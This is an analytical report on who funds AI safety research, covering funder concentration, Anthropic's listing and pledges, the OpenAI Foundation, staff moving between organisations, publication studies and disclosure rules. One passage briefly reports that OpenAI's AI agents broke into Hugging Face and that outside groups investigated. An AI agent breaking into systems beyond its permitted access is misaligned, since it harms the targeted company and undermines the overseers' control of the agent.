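Here *s*₁ is the first funder's share of the money, *s*₂ the second's, and so on. Four equal funders have an effective number of four. With three funders at 50%, 30% and 20%, the squared shares add up to 0.38, so the effective number is 1/0.38, or about 2.6. If the first two funders' money comes from the same fortune, it makes more sense to treat them as one funder with 80%, and the effective number drops to about 1.5.

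Most ties are looser than that. One can represent partial dependence by adding 2*ρs*₁*s*₂ to the sum of the squares, where *ρ* is 0 if the first two funders are independent and 1 if they act as one. In the example, a *ρ* of 0.5 gives an effective number of about 1.9. Nobody seems to have measured *ρ* for AI safety funders, so the formula mainly shows how much the effective number depends on the value one assumes.

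It also matters whether the funders' budgets rise and fall together and whether they favour the same projects. Either can happen without the other. Two siblings who inherit the same shares would have budgets that move together, but they might disagree about which projects to fund. A software billionaire and a government minister get their money from different sources, but they might fund the same projects if they share an adviser.

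The effective number of funders is low even before allowing for ties between them. Coefficient Giving provided 72% of the 2025 money in Manifund's table of AI safety funders, so the effective number for that year is below two, however the other funders divided the rest. Its expected share for 2026 is 54%, which puts the effective number for the table's 13 funders at about three at most. Without the OpenAI Foundation, the maximum would be about 2.5. The table leaves out research councils, so funding for university research on safety in the broad sense is probably less concentrated.

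An anonymous essay, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, quotes the founder of a small safety organisation who described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The founder wasn't a neutral observer, because Coefficient Giving had just declined their request for $1 million, but the funding figures support the complaint.

### Anthropic's listing and pledges

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. That valued the company at a record $1.5 trillion, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The listing also put a market price on three pools of money that Anthropic and its staff have promised to good causes:

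| Pool | Size | Who decides how to spend it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, worth about $70 billion at $83 each | Anthropic's board, until it approves another arrangement |
| Co-founders' pledges | 80% of their equity, about $112 billion | The seven co-founders |
| Employees' pledges, which the company matches | No published total; the matching programme cost $541 million in 2025 | The employees |

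The details of the fund and the matching programme come from Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's filing with the US markets regulator. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (2026) that the co-founders' pledges aren't legally binding. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

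The value of the pledges changes quickly. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put each founder's stake at $14 billion in October, and by late November it was about $20 billion. The shares closed at around $97 on the first day and $88.91 on the second. That one-day fall cut the value of the founders' pledges by roughly $11 billion, about six times what Manifund expects all the funders in its table to give to AI safety in 2026.

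The Public Benefit Fund's value depends on the share price even more than an ordinary shareholder's stake does. Each time the price stays 50% above the last milestone for long enough, the board may add up to another 2% of the company's shares to the fund. The first milestone is $124.50. At that price, the fund's existing shares would be worth 50% more, and with the extra 2% the fund would roughly double in value.

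It may be that little of this money reaches academic safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. Its main example of a problem the fund could address is AI's effect on workers, and it mentions large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups. Direct payments to people who lose their jobs wouldn't change what academics study unless someone also paid economists to evaluate the payments.

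The board controls the fund, and according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the directors. This gives the directors some room to make grants that shareholders would dislike. But they still run Anthropic, so it would be odd for them to fund a campaign to close it down.

### The OpenAI Foundation

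The OpenAI Foundation held assets worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly shares in OpenAI. This figure deserves some caution because it comes from *OpenAI基金会资助两百多个组织，具体都投了啥项目？* (理财随手记, 2026), a Chinese finance blog article that AI software wrote from public information. The article also reports that the foundation's grants were $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, and that it approved $1 billion in eight months of 2026.

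Almost all the 2025 money went to 208 American nonprofits, with no restrictions on how they used it. The OpenAI Foundation now has three priority programmes, including life sciences and "AI resilience". The resilience programme supports practical technical ways to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. A computer scientist's method for containing AI agents would fit that description better than a political scientist's study of whether governments should restrict them.

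The foundation's wealth depends almost entirely on OpenAI, but its grants don't have to. Giving away $1 billion would use 0.6% of its $167 billion. If OpenAI lost half its value, the foundation could still give away $1 billion a year for about 80 years, provided it could find buyers for its shares. Finding buyers should get easier once OpenAI lists on a stock exchange, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects in 2027.

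### Two early investors

Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was one of Anthropic's first investors and attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article about the investment. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

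The transfer ended Moskovitz's personal financial interest in Anthropic, but perhaps not his philanthropy's dependence on the company. If the nonprofit still holds the shares, the amount it can give away rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. As long as the nonprofit's name is secret, outsiders can't check whether it funds safety research at all. Coefficient Giving's past spending didn't depend on the listing, though. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, and Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook.

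Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to restrict AI but has also become much richer from it. He led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in May 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) reports that the stake has since made him a billionaire.

SaferAI's grades of AI companies' safety practices provide a small test of whether Tallinn's stake in Anthropic matters. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but has downgraded it three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. The downgrades suggest that SaferAI is willing to criticise a company its funder partly owns. It is less clear whether the stake affects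 the ranking, since Anthropic might come first because it is safer than its competitors or because the criteria suit it.

### How much AI wealth could add

Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the value of leading American AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to planned charitable giving. Alexander Berger's similar projection of $40 billion depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, and only Anthropic has done so.

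If 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, that would equal all the AI safety giving Manifund expects in 2026. But global health and animal welfare charities are also preparing for the money, and people often give later than they intend. The historian Benjamin Soskis told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

New donors would make the field's budgets more dependent on AI share prices, but they could also bring more varied preferences. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, and about half take part in its matching programme. A thousand employees giving separately might support projects that no large foundation would choose, but if they all follow the same few advisers, they will behave more like one donor. Berger has said there is plenty of room for other organisations and that Coefficient Giving shouldn't end up "overwhelmingly dominant".

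### Ties between companies and governments

The frontier companies and their suppliers own parts of one another. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, and that Microsoft and Nvidia bought shares alongside the listing. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all contributed to the AI Safety Fund, so three of its four corporate founders now profit when Anthropic does well. But Google's and Microsoft's shares carry no general voting rights, so neither company can use them to influence which research Anthropic supports.

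Government budgets depend less on share prices. Britain has already planned its AI Security Institute's budget for several years, regardless of how Anthropic performs. But governments sometimes choose projects together with the other kinds of funder, as in the Alignment Project and in the National Science Foundation's joint programme with Open Philanthropy.

Joint programmes can pay for more projects, but they give applicants fewer separate chances of funding. Suppose four funders each have a 20% chance of accepting an unusual proposal. If they decide independently, there is a 59% chance that at least one will fund it. If they pool their money and make one decision, the chance may be only 20%. The Alignment Project reduced this problem by allowing each backer to apply its own criteria.

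Governments also depend on companies for access to their systems. *OpenAI signs AI safety research deal with Poland's NASK institute* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agreement to test advanced systems, find weaknesses and strengthen safeguards. The agreement gives the institute a closer look at OpenAI's systems than it could get alone, and a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also depends on AI companies for access, even though it sought donors outside the usual safety funders. It tests unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no legal obligation to provide them. A researcher in that position may avoid a question for fear of losing access, and more varied donors wouldn't prevent that.

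### People who move between funders and companies

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants, but argues that nothing would prevent such influence.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the same move that November, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). Carlsmith had worked mostly on a team that investigated the beliefs behind the organization's choice of causes. The team studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and whether it might try to seize power. At Anthropic, Carlsmith was to help design the character of the company's AI, Claude.

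Carlsmith's move shows that a philanthropy and a frontier company can both value the same person's way of thinking about AI risk, though it gives Anthropic no say in anyone's grants. The two organisations may favour similar research because their staff already agree, in which case cutting every financial tie between them would change little.

Geoffrey Irving's move from the UK AI Security Institute to Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds, connects government to philanthropy. An academic who doubts that debate between AI systems is a promising method might have found Irving influential at two of the field's largest funders or grantees within two years. His expertise is a good reason for both jobs, but the effective number of funders would be calculated as if the two organizations were unrelated.

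### Do these ties leave questions unfunded?

The worry about AI wealth comes down to three steps:

1. The money for safety research depends on the value of AI companies.
2. The people who control the money want that value to stay high.
3. They therefore don't fund research that threatens it.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that research compatible with AI companies' survival gets funded more easily, even if nobody deliberately rejects a proposal, because the companies make people rich and those people fund the organisations that study the companies. Some of the essay's figures are unreliable. It puts Coefficient Giving's total grants for all causes at $336 million, when the true figure is more than $8 billion, but its argument doesn't depend on that number.

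The first step holds for the Anthropic fund and the founders' pledges, and in a weaker sense for the OpenAI Foundation, because it spends so little of its wealth. The step doesn't yet hold for most of Coefficient Giving's money or for governments. Donors can also end the dependence by selling their shares and investing the proceeds elsewhere.

The second step is more plausible for some holders than for others. A founder who gives away 80% of a $20 billion stake keeps $4 billion, so a pledge doesn't remove self-interest. Someone who plans to give everything away may also want the price to rise, to pay for more malaria nets or safety research. But the expected effect of any one study on the price is tiny. Suppose a study has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a law that cuts a company's value by 10%. For a donor with a $100 million stake, the expected loss is $1,000, much less than the cost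 of the study. For a founder with a $20 billion stake, it is $200,000, about as much as a small grant.

Moskovitz is the clearest exception to the second step. When the company listed, he said that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." By then the couple had given their stake away, so they stood to lose less money from the statement than another early investor would have.

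People who dispute the third step often start with Coefficient Giving's support for Redwood Research. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to investigate. Stan treats this as an example of what philanthropic money has made possible. The investigation could embarrass OpenAI, but it could also help OpenAI control its agents and keep selling them. The case shows that a donor with past ties to a frontier company will pay for scrutiny of that company's competitor, but it doesn't show that the donor would pay for research that would shrink the whole industry.

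Tallinn's grants are better evidence, because restricting AI could lower the value of his own investments. But they aren't conclusive about universities, since much of the money probably goes to advocacy.

Even if nobody funded academic research on slowing AI, financial interest might not be the reason. The British government also left the subject out of its alignment call, and its budget doesn't come from AI shares. Funders may think the subject is too political, or may receive few good proposals. Comparing Coefficient Giving's grants before and after Moskovitz gave up the Anthropic stake could help test whether financial interest matters, but the results would be hard to interpret because the funder's technical safety giving more than tripled in the same year.

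Some critics don't want to rely on donors' good intentions. DeVaan, who has studied giving by the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies can't be responsible for "their own definition of what their altruistic mandate is". DeVaan wants governments to do their own research on AI's benefits and harms, which would add a funder whose budget doesn't depend on share prices. But governments that want people to adopt AI also have preferences about research.

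### What a fall in company values would do

Stan argues that outside scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on what the AI companies are worth. A crash in their value could cut independent research even if no donor cared about protecting the companies. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, notes that donors' expected wealth has vanished before, when FTX collapsed.

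Suppose a field gets $60 million a year from AI wealth, $20 million from other philanthropists and $20 million from governments. If AI companies lose half their value and the donors with AI wealth halve their grants, the total falls from $100 million to $70 million. The effective number of funders rises from 2.3 to 2.9, because the largest one has shrunk. By this measure the field's funding has become more diverse, although no researcher has gained a new source of money and some have lost their funding.

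Reserves can delay the damage when funding falls. Redwood's annual revenue dropped from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, long before any fall in AI share prices, and it kept working by spending its savings. Those figures may overstate the loss of funding, because a nonprofit can record a multi-year grant as income in the first year. A university group with two doctoral students usually has much smaller reserves.

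A serious AI accident would create urgent questions for researchers and could also lower the value of the AI shares that fund their work. Donors could avoid much of this problem by selling some of their shares while prices are high and setting the money aside for later grants.

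## What publication records show about funding and safety topics

Most studies of AI papers sort them by where the authors work, because that is easier to find out than who paid for the research. These studies classify a Stanford professor with a Google grant as academic, just like a colleague who has never taken company money. Comparing employers can show what companies' own staff publish, but it is only indirect evidence of how company money affects university research.

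### Safety topics at companies and universities

The most direct comparison of safety topics is by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by staff of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities. They then picked out the safety research in stages:

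1. A search of titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "bias" and "benchmarking" removed about half the papers.
2. An OpenAI model checked the rest and rejected about two-thirds of them, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.
3. A model put each paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, interpretability, or ethics and bias.

Most of the analysis divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

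The companies' safety research focused on alignment and testing, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came almost entirely from universities. But the companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than the universities did, 16% compared with 12%.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords about high-stakes uses and risks, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found 67 matches among 1,527 company papers (4%) and 217 among 3,578 academic papers (6%). These are shares of all generative AI papers, not of safety papers. The AI Disclosures Project's own summary, *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), mistakes one for the other when it puts 96% of companies' "safety" output in areas that matter only before release.

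By the study's own classification, only about 40% of the matching papers are safety research, and for finance the figure is 18%. For example, a paper on summarising hospital records faster could match the keyword "hospital" without examining any harm.

The overall gap of two percentage points also hides differences that run in opposite directions:

| Subject | Academic papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
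| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 8 | 16 |

Companies wrote about factual and coding errors twice as often as universities did. Customers notice these errors and companies can sell a product that has fewer of them, so one would expect companies to study them. The numbers are small, though, and the company rates for medicine and misinformation are based on nine and eight papers, respectively.

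*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about companies' research into AI ethics, but it too compares employers rather than funders.

### What a small gap can mean

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between 4% and 6%. If the papers were a random sample, the true difference would probably lie between 0.4 and 3 percentage points. But another 26 matching company papers would close the gap, and a keyword search could easily miss that many. For example, a study of lonely people who talk to a chatbot every night might use none of the listed words. The sample also leaves out less prominent universities, which Ahmed and Wahed found have fewer ties to companies.

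Even perfect data on the gap between academic and corporate papers wouldn't show how much companies influence academics. Suppose that, without company influence, academics would devote 10% of their papers to high-stakes uses and companies 4%. If company money then lowers the academic share to 6%, the gap shrinks from six points to two. But the gap could also be small without any influence, if academics and companies already had similar priorities.

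A large gap between the topics of companies and universities is just as ambiguous, because academics may deliberately avoid what companies do. Ahmed and Wahed describe a debate at a leading AI conference in 2020 on whether academics should focus on problems "not of immediate interest to industry". Professors who decided they should might move from alignment to bias, which would widen the gap without any funder asking for it.

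Shared incentives could also lead academics and company researchers to study similar topics. Both want publishable results, and experiments on a model are quicker than studies of the people who use it. Companies also hold most of the records of how people use their products, so academics can't easily study deployment. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) suggests that interpretability suits universities because it doesn't need the largest models and leads readily to papers. A funder could therefore find plenty of academics working on interpretability without having steered them towards it.

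Strauss and colleagues offer a different explanation. They think companies' topics reflect both commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk, and that this concern later spread into universities through places like Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy paid to start. If they are right, a philanthropy helped move academics towards the topics companies prefer, and a study that looked only for company money would miss its influence. They support this explanation with a brief history of ideas but do not test it.

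Researchers may also share a funder's beliefs before they receive its money. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community that described close-knit networks, shared jargon and a risk that everyone would come to think alike. In such a community, a grantmaker and a researcher may favour the same topic because they read the same forums.

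The study by Strauss and colleagues is itself an example of the problem. It concluded that researchers neglect harms people already face, and one of its funders was Omidyar Network, which belongs to Humanity AI, the coalition of foundations concerned with those harms. Strauss and colleagues may well have held this view before they received the grant, but nothing in the published record could show whether they did.

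Some collections of safety papers would give a circular measure of funders' influence. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) expanded its collection with papers from 35 labs and some individual authors. The organisations it lists include Redwood Research, FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute. This is a sensible way to find safety papers, but philanthropies and governments decided which of these organisations could grow, so the research in such a collection would look much like what the funders support.

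### Papers sorted by who paid

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* uses the funders thanked in papers' acknowledgements, which avoids the problem with employers. It covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences in Scopus, a large index of publications. The researchers checked by hand every funder named in at least ten papers, and used software to match the rarer names to known companies. About 10% of the papers had company funding, 51% had only public or nonprofit funding, and the rest named no funder.

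The data have several gaps that matter for safety research:

- The index lacked NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, so another conference replaced it.
- The papers stop in 2022, before most of the current research on large language models.
- The study has no category for safety.
- Governments and philanthropies form a single group, so a grant from Open Philanthropy looks the same as one from the National Science Foundation.

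Acknowledgements also leave out a lot of funding. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) compared the CVs of academics who edit journals with published acknowledgements and companies' lists of awards. Together, these public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded one of the editors. If the records for AI researchers are similarly incomplete, the true share of company-funded papers could be much higher than 10%.

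Company-funded AI papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. The study's better-known comparison, that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited against 4% of those with other funding, is less reliable because it divides each group's h-index by its number of papers. An h-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. If a group doubled in size by adding papers as well cited as its existing ones, its h-index would rise but wouldn't double, so the percentage would fall. The method therefore puts the larger group at a disadvantage, and papers with other funding outnumbered company-funded papers five to one.

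The finding that company-funded research is insular is even weaker. Company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than papers in general cited them, but the equivalent gap was larger for papers with other funding and for papers with none. The ten fields that company-funded papers cited most received 77% of those papers' citations, compared with 75% and 72% for the other two groups. Choosing the fields that way helped to produce the difference.

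Higher citation counts could still help a funder steer a field. A doctoral student looking for a topic is more likely to come across a paper with 86 citations than one with 10, and may build on it. But a company may simply have funded researchers whose work was already popular.

### Professors with company money

Counting people instead of papers gives much higher figures. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) checked whether computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. The published percentages leave out the many professors whose websites didn't have enough information. The last column below shows the range each percentage could fall in, depending on whether none or all of those professors had taken company money.

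| Professors | With known funding | Share of these with company money | Possible share of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All computer science | 149 of 267 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 83 of 135 | 58% | 36–74% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 33 of 49 | 58% | 39–71% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted jobs, internships and support during graduate school, the share with a company tie rose to 84% for all professors and 97% for those with a paper on ethics. Company ties were therefore common at four elite departments, but these figures don't show that the companies influenced research, since a professor who interned at Microsoft as a student may have chosen every later topic without considering the company.

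Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need money will adapt their work to what companies like to fund, but they don't claim that companies intended to influence anyone. Their argument is plausible, but their data can't test it because they didn't compare the professors' topics before and after the funding. The ethics researchers were also no more likely to have had company funding than AI professors in general, so there is no sign in these figures that companies singled them out.

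The measured share of papers with company ties can depend more on how a study defines a tie than on the ties themselves. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language technology and found that 28% had a company employee as an author. Its figure for 2022 was 36%, while another count, which covered the whole archive from which the study drew its papers, put that year's share at 13%. Fewer than 3% of the papers in the study had only company authors, so most "company" research in this field was joint work, and sorting it into company and academic topics is partly arbitrary.

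### When ties and topics line up

Social media research offers the best evidence so far that company ties are associated with particular topics. Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had recently funded, employed or worked with. They found such ties for 49% of the papers. They then grouped the papers into five topics based on shared references.

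Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, such as experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm from the platforms' own design. Ties were about as common in the other three topics, including mental health, as in the whole sample. The pattern fits the worry that companies draw attention to users and away from products, but the mental health result fits less well, because companies had an obvious interest in that subject too.

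Companies also concentrated their support on a few people. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a recorded tie to a company, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether companies sought out successful researchers or helped make them successful. They also can't tell whether the ties changed anyone's topic or whether companies chose people whose interests already suited them.

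Companies can also influence topics through the tools they release. For *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) read 100 papers from a leading language conference in 2022. Of these, 87 used a pretrained model, and companies had made nearly all such models. Companies also produced at least three times as many of the models, datasets and earlier results that the papers relied on most as their share of publications would suggest.

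Aitken and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove companies have captured the field, because nobody knows what researchers would have done without the companies' models. Heavy use may just mean that the models are good. Still, a model's release makes only some questions easier to study, even for a professor who has never had a company grant.

Reviewers can also spread a company's standards. In interviews for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), researchers disagreed about how companies had affected academic work. One complained that DeepMind's influence had led people to think meaningful research had to have big results on Atari video games. The reviewers who held this view didn't necessarily work for DeepMind. Many interviewees who had moved to companies said their type of research had not fundamentally changed, which suggests that the companies had hired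 them for what they already did.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) found that 82% of surveyed language researchers at universities thought companies had too much influence on the field, as did 58% of those in industry. But researchers can hold that opinion without ever having changed topic for money.

Government funding raises the same problem of cause and effect. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) examines the US Defense Department's calls for AI research and finds that the military and the academics shape each other's priorities. Officials write calls around technologies that laboratories say they can deliver, and academics then present their work as serving military needs. A match between a call and the papers that follow it therefore doesn't show which group influenced the other.

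### Comparing winners with narrow losers

All of these studies lack a comparison group of similar researchers who didn't get the money. The most promising way to find one is to use a list of applicants with their reviewers' scores. If a funder supports every proposal that scores 70 or more, applicants with 71 are probably much like those with 69, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the grant.

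The useful measure is the share of each person's papers on the funder's topic, before and after the decision. It helps to add a third group, people with similar earlier work who never applied. These invented figures show what different explanations predict:

| What happened | Narrow winners | Narrow losers | Similar people who didn't apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection only | 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% | 60% → 60% |
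| The grant redirected the winners | 20% → 50% | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% |
| The call redirected everyone who applied | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% | 20% → 20% |
| The topic became fashionable | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% |
| The grant kept people on the topic | 60% → 60% | 60% → 20% | 60% → 20% |

The winners look the same in the first and last rows, although the grant had no effect in one and a large effect in the other. The third row is ambiguous even with all three groups, as in Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study, because people who were already changing direction may be more likely to apply. Papers and drafts from the months before the call would help identify them.

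Small samples are a serious obstacle to comparing funded and rejected applicants. Britain's Alignment Project had 60 winners and 41 rejected applicants on its shortlist. If the share of papers on the topic typically varies by 30 percentage points from one researcher to another, a comparison of all 101 would reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. If the comparison included only 20 people on each side of the funding cutoff, that minimum would rise to about 27 points. Several funders would probably need to pool their records to detect smaller differences.

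Rejected applicants may also get funding for the same project elsewhere. If half of them do, comparing them with successful applicants will show about half the true effect of having a grant. Researchers would therefore need to know who later funded the rejected applicants. University records could help, since they cover staff proposals to many funders. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of American federal research funding, used confidential proposal records from two universities, so access is possible under a data agreement.

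Topic coding has to distinguish researchers who have changed their work from those who only describe it differently. Suppose a professor who tests image classifiers wins an alignment grant and starts to call the same tests "alignment evaluations". A model that classifies papers by their titles and abstracts, like the one Strauss and colleagues used, might record a change of topic. Coders should also compare methods, datasets and references, without knowing which researchers won grants.

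### When a funder arrives or leaves

A second approach needs no applicant scores. It follows researchers who depend on a funder, and similar researchers who don't, through the funder's arrival or departure. The estimated effect is

(*E*₂ − *E*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

where *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the exposed group's share of papers on the topic before and after the event, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the same shares for the comparison group.

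Anthropic's $200 million economics fund could be used to test whether funding changes what researchers study. It is open mainly to institutions with experience of field experiments, so economists elsewhere have much less chance of a grant. If the share of papers about AI rose from 5% to 25% among economists at eligible institutions and from 5% to 15% among the rest, the estimated effect of the fund would be the difference between the two increases, or 10 percentage points. This estimate would be credible only if both groups had been moving towards AI at the same pace for several years before the fund opened.

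A funder's departure usually shows the effect of funding on research topics better than its arrival does, because funders tend to enter fields that are already growing. But this holds only if the funder leaves for reasons unrelated to the research. The collapse of FTX met that condition until Open Philanthropy rescued some of the projects. The American government's grant cancellations don't meet it, because officials chose which grants to cancel by subject.

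Bosten and Kleinberg suggest a similar comparison of researchers before and after they join a company. Their dataset is public, so this would take little work, but researchers choose when to join. A researcher may join a company because they have already become interested in its problems, and their later papers would then look like a result of the company's influence.

An experiment could avoid some of these difficulties. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* offered academics hypothetical grants of random size and length and asked which research strategies they would pursue. The same method could vary the topic. One professor might choose between $400,000 for any project and $600,000 for work on AI oversight, while another is offered $1 million for the oversight work. The answers would show roughly how much extra money it takes to get academics to choose oversight, although accepting a hypothetical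 grant is easier than spending a year learning a new field.

In Holman and Bruner's model, funding also steers a field more slowly, through newcomers. To detect this effect, a study would also have to record the topics of doctoral students supervised by grant winners and losers, and wait long enough for those students to start choosing their own topics.

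## What researchers must disclose about their funding

Anyone who sorts papers by funder has to rely on what authors and funders make public. The public record takes three forms:

- A funding statement names who paid for a particular paper.
- A competing interests statement lists an author's other relevant ties, such as consulting work for a company or shares in it.
- A grant list shows whom a funder has paid, and for what.

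Authors disclose their funding one paper at a time, so only a list of a funder's grants can show which topics it has favoured or avoided. Suppose a philanthropy pays for 40 papers on interpretability and none on legal liability for AI accidents. The authors can correctly name the philanthropy in all 40 papers, but someone who reads one of them will not learn that the philanthropy funded no work on liability.

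### Rules in medicine and economics

Many medical journals use a common disclosure form from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Authors list all support for the paper itself, then their other ties from the past 36 months. The form covers consulting fees, shares, travel, and donated equipment or services.

American law also requires companies that make drugs and medical devices to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, including consulting fees and research money, and the government publishes the reports in a register. O'Connor and Callender contrast reforms like this register with the near absence of rules in philosophy. The register's main advantage is that a journal can check an author's statement against a record the author didn't write. No such register exists for AI companies' payments to academics.

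The American Economic Association requires authors in its journals to name any interested party that has given them at least $10,000 over the past three years. In-kind support, such as access to data, also counts. A party can be "interested" for ideological or political reasons as well as financial ones, so a philanthropy that wants governments to regulate AI would count. Authors must also disclose whether anyone else had the right to review the paper before it circulated.

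### Rules at AI conferences

Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences, whose rules vary a lot. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) sets out the options for organisers, who can ban papers whose authors have certain financial interests, require disclosure at submission or in the final version, or leave disclosure to the authors.

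The machine learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to disclose their funding in the final version of a paper. Its *Funding Transparency Statement* covers outside support for any aspect of the work during the previous 36 months. Authors must also list other financial relationships that might seem to have influenced the paper, "regardless of the amount of compensation".

At ICML, another leading machine learning conference, authors disclose conflicts earlier, when they submit a paper. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, only the program chairs and integrity chair see these disclosures, but they can share limited details if reviewers need them. If the paper is accepted, its authors then publish a brief summary of relevant conflicts and financial support.

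ICML's example of a conflict of interest is company money for work that "evaluates or promotes the funder's product", which concerns bias in a paper's results. A company-funded paper on the mathematics of interpretability doesn't test a product, so its authors might name the company as a funder and see no conflict, even if the company chose the topic.

FAccT, the main conference on fairness and accountability in computing, came closer to recording funders' influence on the research question. Its *funding sources disclosure* (2023) required authors to describe each funder's role in the "design and conduct of the study", the data, the analysis and the manuscript. Authors could still meet this requirement without revealing that a funder had influenced their choice of topic. A professor who answered a call for research on deceptive models could truthfully write that the funder had no part in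 designing the study, although the call had set the topic. FAccT (2026) still allows unlimited extra pages for sections such as acknowledgements and competing interests, so page limits don't prevent authors from giving a fuller statement.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) did not require authors to submit a conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg examined its code of ethics. They found this odd, because the same researchers have to declare their interests when they publish in journals. They proposed a short statement or a checkbox on the submission form.

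The rules treat four common kinds of company tie differently:

- **Computing credits.** NeurIPS names cloud computing services and donated hardware. The medical form would cover credits as a donated service.
- **Model access.** Neither NeurIPS nor ICML names it. Early access to an unreleased model probably counts as outside support at NeurIPS, but an author could easily overlook it.
- **Shares.** The medical form names stock and stock options. NeurIPS's examples are all payments or donations, so a researcher might not think of shares.
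- **Consulting.** The medical form and the American Economic Association name it. At NeurIPS it falls under revenue from outside the project, and at ICML authors have to judge whether it could seem to influence the paper.

The omission of shares from disclosure rules matters more now that Anthropic is a listed company. If a professor left a job there four years ago and kept the shares, the job falls outside NeurIPS's 36-month window, but the professor may still stand to gain or lose more money from the shares than from any grant.

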